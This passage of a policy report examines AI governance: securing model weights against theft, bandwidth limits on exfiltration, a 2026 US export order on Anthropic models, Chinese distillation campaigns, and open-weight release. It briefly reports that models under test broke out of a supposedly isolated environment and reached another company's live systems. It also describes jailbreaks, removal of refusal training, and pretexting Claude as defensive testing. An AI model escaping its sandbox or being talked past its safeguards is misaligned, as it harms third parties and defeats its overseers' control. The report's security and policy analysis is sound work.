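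Memory is a more serious obstacle than distance. With this method, every site has to hold the entire model, and training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. Sixteen H100s could therefore train a model with about 80 billion weights, whereas V3 has 671 billion. Developers can reduce the memory they need or split one model between sites, but splitting it brings back much of the traffic the method was meant to avoid. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because most of the work is running the model on practice problems, which each site can do separately.

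Cloud companies might not notice a customer who trained this way on rented chips. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic, and in one set of tests it was right 95 per cent of the time. But its accuracy falls when the customer divides the work among several companies, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Researchers also haven't systematically tested it against customers who are trying to hide their training.

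A developer that spreads its chips across many small clusters still has to get them from a supplier. Four hundred clusters of 16 H100s contain 6,400 chips, which the supplier can count before shipping them. Export controls should therefore work better against this kind of training than data centre inspections, unless the developer can buy the chips through hundreds of small, apparently unrelated companies.

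## Whether a closed model can be kept from theft and foreign use

Someone who steals a finished model doesn't need to train one, so limits on training don't stop them. A developer can protect the weights with guards, isolated machines and checks on its staff. A government can also forbid the developer to send the model abroad or let foreigners use it, but such export laws mainly restrain the developer and its paying customers. They are unlikely to deter a spy who is already breaking the law, so preventing theft depends mostly on security.

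### RAND's five levels

RAND published its five security levels in 2024, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level describes the strongest attacker that the defences would probably stop, and adds new measures to those of the level below:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Buildings | Machines | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers attacking at random | A cloud company's ordinary data centre | Two-step logins, records of who had access | Basic training for new employees |
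| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guards, a log of visitors | Weights on servers only, with every copy tracked | Regular training and drills |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices | Software for using the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence | A programme to detect disloyal insiders |
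| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | More guards, no personal devices near the weights | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers | Occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters | A completely isolated network; eight layers | Safeguards equal to those for top-secret work |

The layers are independent so that one still works when another fails. At the higher levels, RAND assumes that attackers know of software flaws that nobody else has discovered, so any single defence may be useless.

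Level 4 should stop the kind of operation that a leading intelligence agency can mount more than a hundred times a year. Level 5 is for the handful of operations that such an agency cares about most. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026, compares one of these to the work of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, over several years and with a budget of up to $1 billion.

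RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a major risk but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could never be secure unless that number fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can ease this conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without giving them the file that contains its weights.

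The levels are based on informed opinion, not tests. The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a major state's best effort. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

### Leaks so far

The two leaks RAND had in mind were of a Meta language model, in March 2023, and a Mistral model, reported in January 2024. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral had given its model to an early customer. Security at the developers' own data centres couldn't have prevented either leak, because the copies were already somewhere else.

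No developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them, and national security experts told its researchers that most such operations never become public. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

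### Where the laboratories stand

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls. For example, an employee who needs access to the model's weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. About 5 per cent of the company's employees worked on security.

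These protections cover much the same outside attackers as RAND's level 3, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. They also cover broad, untargeted attacks by states, but not attacks by a state that specifically targets Anthropic or by an insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. A disgruntled engineer could easily be such an insider, so the protections fall short of level 3 in this respect.

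Anthropic left out targeted attacks by states because it expected testing to confirm that the model wouldn't make states much more dangerous. That was reasonable when its main worry was amateurs getting help with biological and chemical weapons. It is less reasonable for a model that finds serious flaws in every major operating system, since even a well-equipped spy agency would want such a model.

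Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company's most powerful models still had these protections in February 2026. That month the company replaced its plans for stricter levels with goals it thought it could reach alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the stricter safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and cites RAND's conclusion about level 5.

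The hardest part of level 5 is the isolated network, because AI researchers constantly move code and data in and out. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype for doing its main work under extreme security, largely to measure how much this would slow its staff. It hadn't focused on the corresponding physical protections, but it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also aimed to complete most of a long list of other security improvements by July 2027.

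OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind contributed to the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, though contributors didn't necessarily endorse all of it. The non-profit task force behind the draft wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

Under the draft, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, where only approved code could run. People would enter through double doors that stop others from following them in, and nobody would work alone. Phones, cameras and microphones would stay outside. The draft also calls for chips that resist physical tampering, which developers would have to request from manufacturers years in advance. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

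The enclaves in this plan would be on a network with no outside connections, so a company couldn't sell internet access to a model protected this way. The draft is mainly for laboratories that use their best models for internal AI research. A company that also wanted to sell such a model would have to keep another copy behind weaker defences, and a thief could try to steal that copy instead.

Level 5 may also arrive too late. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, one or two years before the task force expects level 5 to be ready.

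Companies can also be wrong about how isolated their machines are. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test for failing to isolate the environment properly and to give the models firm boundaries. The incident wasn't a theft of weights, but a thief could also use a way out that the owner doesn't know about.

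### Making a file slow to steal

A developer can use the size of a model's weights to protect them. If the only connection out of a data centre is slow enough, stealing a large file takes so long that somebody will probably notice. The time is simply the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection:

| What leaves | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits | At 1 megabit |
|---|---|---|---|
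| 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each (1.4 terabytes) | 3.1 hours | 13 days | 130 days |
| The same weights at 1 bit each (0.35 terabytes) | 47 minutes | 3.2 days | 32 days |
| A small model (31 gigabytes) | 4 minutes | 6.9 hours | 2.9 days |
| Two pages of notes (5 kilobytes) | 0.00004 seconds | 0.004 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

The limit on how much data can leave the data centre has to be built into the hardware, so that a hacker who controls every computer inside still can't raise it. Defenders then don't need to know how the hacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

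A thief would also have to share the connection with the model's legitimate users. Using all of a 10-megabit connection for 13 days would cut them off, and the owner would almost certainly notice. A thief who used only a hundredth of it would need three and a half years.

But legitimate users need some of that capacity. At about 4 bytes per token, 10 megabits a second carries roughly 300,000 tokens a second, enough for 6,000 people each receiving 50 tokens a second. That would suit a company's own researchers, but a service with a million people using it at once would need 1.6 gigabits a second. At that speed, two hours of answers would contain as much data as the whole weights file. Pictures and video would need much more capacity.

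RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The experts may have had different settings in mind. Both groups could be right if the first was thinking of a research laboratory and the second of a public chatbot.

Developers can lower the limit on outgoing data if their models send out less. They can delete a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer, or compress the text, which shrinks much more than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further and having a weaker model write the full reply to the user and query the most capable model only for short answers. Very little data would then leave the most sensitive machines, which run the stronger model.

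The main weakness of this defence is that weights can be compressed too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that about 1 bit per weight is feasible if the recipient can retrain the model afterwards. That would cut the 13 days to about three. But retraining takes chips, so a chip shortage would make the smaller file less useful. The defence gives small models little protection because their files are already small.

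A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the draft standard combines it with searches, bans on devices and a rule against working alone. The limit would also make it harder for developers to train one model across several sites, because any transfer between enclaves above the limit would have to go by encrypted disk. A training run that exchanged results once a day by courier would be very different from today's.

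Anthropic had preliminary limits on outgoing data by May 2025. It expected the limits eventually to become strict enough that even a thief who had broken into its systems would struggle to finish copying out the model before someone noticed.

Defenders can also check whether the data leaving a server is really the model's output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such checks with slow connections, identity checks on users, and a rule that a server may send only one message for each request it receives. By October 2026 Anthropic was running a prototype on its live service that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Combined with a strict limit on outgoing data, such a check would leave very little room for hidden data.

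### Secrets that fit in a conversation

None of this protects training methods, as the last row of the table shows. Sending out two pages of notes would take a week only if the developer limited the connection to one bit every 15 seconds, and no model could do useful work at that rate. An employee can also remember what the notes say.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the idea of five security levels to methods and identify 44 ways methods could leak. Participants in their study thought many of the leaks through people were highly feasible even for unskilled outsiders, who may only have to listen. Employees reveal information in casual conversation, at conferences and at social events, and limits on a network cannot prevent that.

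The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people know the whole of any important method. At the two lowest levels, this requires little more than good ordinary security. The third level adds formal rules on which documents are sensitive, separate networks, and a programme to detect disloyal insiders. At the fourth and fifth levels, researchers would work in sealed-off groups in shielded rooms, pass government-style vetting, and accept restrictions on whom they talk to and where they travel.

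These restrictions would probably hurt research more than guarding the weights does. An engineer can use a model without having a copy of its weights, but researchers improve methods largely by talking to each other. A developer might therefore protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would accept that choice if the developer thought its weights were the likelier target. They also point out that stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a developer can't protect its methods while neglecting its weights.

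Vetting by nationality would be especially damaging because, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, as many as 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad. If they were sent away, they would also take what they know to their next employer, spreading methods faster than almost any spy could.

Secrecy can therefore slow the spread of methods, but a determined country will probably still get many of them. After that, only a shortage of chips would hold it back.

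### The first control on weights

The short-lived Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to American export controls, under classification number 4E091, but no developer ever had to comply.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the control covered model weights rather than models themselves, so a foreign customer could have kept sending questions to a model in the United States.

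It would probably have done little to stop theft directly. It would have affected security mainly by limiting how many foreign data centres held a copy. That has some value, since both leaks RAND counted came from copies outside the developer's control. But by Kaplan's account, most Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below the threshold.

### Eighteen days in June

In its next attempt, Commerce named two models instead of setting a threshold. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to the Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

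Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse and was on general sale. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected users.

Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everybody that day. Checking passports at login wouldn't have been enough, because many companies had built the models into their own sales systems and programming tools, which send requests automatically. An American company's account might pass on a question from an engineer in Toronto or from a Canadian in Texas.

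On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic said these partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter didn't exempt Fable 5, the safer version the public had been using. A list of approved organisations is much easier to apply than a test of every user's nationality, but it leaves out most of the people who were using the model lawfully.

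The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. It had lasted 18 days.

### Why the order was new

The June letter relied on two provisions. One, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

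The law firm Mayer Brown found the letter unusual in several respects. If it controlled the model itself, rather than the model's weights or source code, that was unprecedented. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, whereas the department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, took the opposite view of remotely used software. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it didn't already have that power. And the department had never before used a provision about the spies of particular countries to justify a ban on all foreigners.

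Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Because the order ended within weeks, the same legal questions may come up the next time the government wants to restrict a model.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. According to public reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could use a jailbreak to reach the model's full hacking abilities.

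Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports other explanations for the order in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Some people blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. Others saw the order as the next step in a quarrel with the Pentagon over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. Froman doubts that anyone will ever know which explanation is correct.

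Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. By the company's account, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it had found a few minor ones that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked across many kinds of hacking. Anthropic accepted that someone would probably find one eventually, but thought that recalling models over narrow flaws would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

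Anthropic was losing business, so it had a reason to play the danger down, and outsiders couldn't check the government's evidence. Even so, the order was a poor remedy for a jailbreak. A trick that gets past a model's safeguards works just as well for an American criminal, and the order formally left Americans free to use both models. It would make more sense if the aim was to keep Mythos from foreign spies, though banning Canadians and Britons did little to achieve that and caused a lot of harm.

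Anthropic didn't object to government control in principle. It wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process based on technical facts.

### The reaction abroad

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access to the models without warning, and that their contracts gave them no remedy. Some of them were using the models to find weaknesses in their own computers.

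Competitors quickly took advantage of the order. Besides Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Graylin and Rosenwasser mention an open model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, released two days after the order, and one from the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised it as free of export-control risk. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that nobody could cut them off. As with GLM-5.2, the order probably affected how the models were advertised more than the models themselves.

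Froman thinks other countries now have to choose between American models they could lose access to at any moment and open models, mostly Chinese, that are slightly worse and carry risks of their own. He expects many will still prefer independence. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, share facilities with their neighbours and run open models on their own machines, since few could afford to train a leading model. This would make them less dependent on American models, but they would still need chips to run the open ones, and most of these chips come from American companies.

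### How long a lock has to last

Keeping a model secret is useful only until someone publishes an equally good one. For hacking ability, that was taking four to seven months by mid-2026. Security that holds for a year may therefore be enough for any one model, although the developer has to protect each new model too.

By that standard, limits on outgoing data look good. Even if a thief compressed the weights to 1 bit each, sending them out using a hundredth of a 10-megabit connection would take almost 11 months. By then an open model would probably have caught up. But a popular commercial service needs a much faster connection.

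| Defence | Whom it can hold back | Whom or what it probably can't | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security at about level 3 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies | A major state that targets the company | Probably until an open model catches up |
| Security at level 5, which nobody has yet | Possibly even a major state | Thieves who go after a less protected copy | Perhaps for years, for a model used only internally |
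| Strict limits on outgoing data | Anyone copying a large model over the network | Anyone after methods or small models | Days to years, depending on the limit |
| Dividing up knowledge of methods | Casual listeners and most outsiders | Determined states, staff who change jobs | Probably months |
| Export controls on use | Lawful customers, including allies | Thieves, and people who lie about who they are | Until the order ends or an open model catches up |

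Foreign states don't always need to steal a model to use it. Anthropic didn't offer Claude in China, yet the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 spying campaign used it against about 30 organisations by telling Claude that the work was defensive testing. Anthropic caught the group and cut off its access, as it did with the attackers in Mexico. A developer can't cut off access to a stolen copy, so one that has to choose should probably worry more about losing the weights than about a foreigner opening an account.

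Export controls on use took effect within hours in June, and the government could reverse them just as easily. Even if the order had stayed in force all summer, it would have kept hacking ability like that of Mythos Preview from foreigners for only about two months, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. The foreigners most likely to obey the order were those using the models for defence.

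## Distillation and open release

Distillation and open release both spread AI capabilities without anyone shipping chips or stealing weights. In distillation, competitors train their own models on the answers of a developer's model, so the developer can keep its weights secret and still lose much of their value. An open release gives everyone the finished model, without the further training that distillation requires.

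### How distillation works

A developer that wants to copy a skill usually takes four steps:

1. It gathers thousands or millions of questions in the area where it wants its own model to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. It throws out the bad answers. If the answer is a program, for example, the developer can run it to see whether it works.
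4. It trains its own model (the student) to predict the saved answers piece by piece, much as the student earlier learned to predict ordinary web pages.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents on distillation. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, one 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University started with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Since then the practice has spread from universities into industry, and Chinese companies have written software to automate it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a developer can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it as often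 as it likes.

The teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers and how distillers can use a strong model to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

### What the student learns

DeepSeek trained several small Qwen models on the answers of its own R1. Epoch AI compares their scores, in per cent:

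| Model | Weights | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | PhD-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion, of which 37 billion work on each token | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

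Step-by-step reasoning on familiar kinds of problem transfers very well. Even the smallest student solves most of the easier mathematics problems. But on the science questions it scores little more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Small models can store fewer facts, and OpenAI's "mini" models also do worse than their teachers at recalling knowledge. Anson Ho of Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

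Dangerous skills can transfer too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own experiments, a student model trained on a leading model's answers could help with dangerous biology or hacking, although those answers contained little about either. General reasoning is useful for almost everything, so a developer can't keep these skills from a student just by having its model refuse dangerous questions, and the student doesn't inherit that model's safeguards.

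Learning from the answers takes very little compute. Ho estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. At the usual six operations per weight per token, training the 32-billion-weight student on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave unmonitored could do it in about 13 hours. Ho says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training the same student on all of them would take the 16 chips two weeks and use a fifth of the compute that the treaty allows for retraining an existing model.

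But the student has to be a good model already. Each trillion tokens of its original training takes 250 times as much compute as those 4 billion tokens, and leading models train on many trillions. To reason well across many kinds of task, the student probably also needs a lot of its own reinforcement learning afterwards, which distillation can't fully replace.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because large-scale copying takes advanced chips, but this is only partly convincing. Collecting the answers takes hardly any chips in China because the answers are generated on Anthropic's chips, so the distiller is in effect using American compute that isn't counted under any chip rule. A chip shortage does limit how good a student model the distiller can start with and how much it can improve that model afterwards.

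### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

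The numbers then rose quickly. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a Washington think tank, adds a June accusation against Alibaba, which brings the total to at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories in all, and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same three months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Moonshot had also forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, and shown those customers Claude's answers as Kimi's.

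These are one company's counts of its competitors' behaviour, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified them. But the US government backs the general accusation. In a joint advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of "systematic" distillation, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

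The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model. Alibaba later collected more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot built the better model.

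Copying alone doesn't easily explain the timing either. Using Epoch AI's index, SCSP estimates that China was about 26 points behind in September 2023, three behind in January 2025, and nine behind that November. The gap was narrowest a year before Anthropic's first public accusation. Chinese developers may already have been distilling OpenAI's models by then, and SCSP accepts that test scores can't distinguish copying from good engineering. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

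### Standard technique or theft?

US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI. It said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that China's embassy in Washington had earlier denied the American accusations. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai think Washington has used the issue of distillation to unite Congress and the executive branch behind a common agenda.

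The Chinese officials are right about the technique. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google makes its Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and that academics often distil the major companies' models for research. Beren sees little fundamental difference between Chinese distillation and American developers' training on answers from human experts. Beijing encourages distillation to get small, cheap models into factories, but Reuters found no official document with instructions for companies to distil American models.

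The American complaint is mainly about fake accounts, stolen credit cards and broken terms of service. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants the United States to punish large-scale fraud with sanctions but not restrict distillation itself. He thinks nobody could enforce a ban on distillation, because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He expects stopping the fraud to slow Chinese progress but not end it.

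The legal dispute matters little for chip controls, because a student model learns just as much from answers its developer paid for honestly.

### Keeping distillers out

AI companies look for groups of accounts that send unusually similar requests, check who their customers are, and share signs of abuse with each other and with cloud companies. They also hide most of a model's reasoning, which is the most valuable part of the output for a distiller.

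Distillers have kept finding ways around these defences. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each a different attempt to draw out Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Distillers can also buy saved conversations from resellers, often without the users' knowledge.

Withholding a model altogether seems to work better. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models. Infobae reports that Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, the publicly available version, but found its defences too hard to get past and switched to the older Opus 4.6. But a company that withheld all its best models would lose most of its income, so it can protect only a few this way.

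By November these defences had helped to delay new models from Z.ai and Moonshot. But Moonshot could copy Google's and Meta's models instead, and as long as one leading developer is easy to copy, the others' defences achieve much less. Z.ai could also make progress through better model design. That month it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times its size, the Business Times reports.

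### Testing Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Within a week the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few weeks when K3 came out, so any copying from it could have affected only the end of K3's training.

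*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports the first results from the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' code in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for earlier stages such as crashing the program or changing its memory. At the last and most serious stage, the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The other test is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network mentioned earlier.

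| Test | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to the last stage | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 11 of 32 | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best two |

(The 76 per cent comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.)

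K3 clearly outperformed earlier open models but fell short of the best closed ones. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found much the same. K3 made progress on a set of long attacks where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, but had no confirmed success on a harder set. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at building attacks. This is plausible because closed models usually refuse requests to build attacks, so their answers would contain few examples to learn from.

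The tests could understate or overstate the risk. No successes in 41 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the testers had deliberately left a route through it, so real companies should be harder to attack.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal with an ordinary account would get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. So K3 may well be more useful to a criminal, even though the closed models are better at hacking.

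K3's weakness at building attacks also didn't protect anyone for long. In October, Epoch AI reported that a newer open model, GLM-5.3, had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, which reveal where the flaws are. The test differed from ExploitBench, so the results aren't directly comparable.

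### Why nobody can undo a release

If Moonshot deleted K3 from its website, every existing copy would keep working. Anyone with a copy can repost it in any country, with or without changes. A court could order a hosting company to remove the file, but the court has no way to find copies on private disks. The developer also can't fix a dangerous flaw in other people's copies, whereas a company with a closed model can fix it for all users at once.

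Removing the safeguards is easy too. The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate programs on its own servers to check the questions and answers. People who download a model can leave out the checking programs and train the refusals out of the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that removing the refusals takes a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes. It takes so little training because refusal training mostly teaches a model when to refuse and leaves its knowledge in place.

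Retraining a model as large as K3 takes more hardware than most people have, but only one person has to do it and publish the result.

A developer could instead remove the dangerous knowledge before release, as some Chinese companies have started to do with hacking. This probably works better for biology, where a developer can leave particular papers out of the training data, than for hacking, which depends largely on ordinary programming skill. Someone with enough data and chips could also train the model on what was left out.

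The law offers little help here. Under European guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that removing safeguards takes far too little compute to qualify as significant.

### The case for open models

Open models are the only leading models that most countries can run themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 had ones with GPUs. The United States and China together had nearly as many cloud regions with GPUs as the rest of the world. A health ministry without a large data centre can still download a small model, adapt it to the local language and run it on ordinary servers, without sending patients' records abroad.

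Open weights also make a model easier to check. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the government testers could run only some of their tests before the release, and AISI planned to run fuller tests once it could download the weights. Independent researchers can study the same copy for years without worrying that the developer has changed it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that such scrutiny makes open models safer, although by April 2026 Meta seemed to be moving away from open release. Scrutiny helps people decide whether to use a model, but it does much less to stop people who want to misuse it, since they can ignore the findings.

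The third argument is independence, and the American order of June 2026 made it much stronger. Companies that were running an open model that month lost nothing. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this hedge is vulnerable to politics. The US Treasury has threatened Chinese developers with sanctions, and a developer can stop publishing new versions at any time. A downloaded copy would still work, but it would gradually fall behind newer models.

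I find these arguments convincing for most models, including many that are very good at ordinary work, but much less so for a model that could help a novice start a pandemic. A poorer country gains a lot from a good medical assistant and almost nothing from public instructions for making a pathogen, and it would probably suffer more than a rich country from an outbreak. But the same model may provide both, and its developer has to find that out before publishing it.

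### What chips still limit

Once a model is public, a user needs only enough hardware to run one copy, which for K3 is about 20 H100s. Distillation can then transfer many of the same skills to smaller models that need far less hardware. The defences that closed developers use against distillation, such as closing accounts, don't work against someone who runs the teacher model on their own hardware.

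Chips still limit how much anyone can use the model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after announcing K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let companies with more chips serve the customers that Moonshot couldn't. Export controls may therefore encourage open releases, which make the controls less useful, because a developer with too few chips to sell much access to its model loses less revenue by giving it away. Chinese companies have other reasons to publish, such as winning users abroad, so I wouldn't rely much on this explanation without better evidence.

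Access to chips also limits the development of later models, because someone who has K3's weights would still need chips to train K4. Export controls can probably do no more about new open models than delay the training runs that produce them.

After a model is published, the controls work only by making compute scarcer or more expensive, which hardly matters to a criminal with one target. If a chip shortage made compute ten times as expensive, each of those attacks on Firefox would have cost about $10,000, which is still cheap for access to Firefox users' computers.

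## Chips that report or limit their own use

An export licence controls the sale of a chip, but a smuggler who gets the chip past customs can use it like any other owner. Several proposals would extend control beyond the sale by building it into the chip's hardware or software. The mildest would reveal roughly where a chip is, and the most ambitious would stop it from working unless a government kept renewing its licence.

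### Timing a signal

A location check relies on trusted servers in known places, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. It has four steps:

1. A server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer put into it, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.
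4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time gives a maximum distance.

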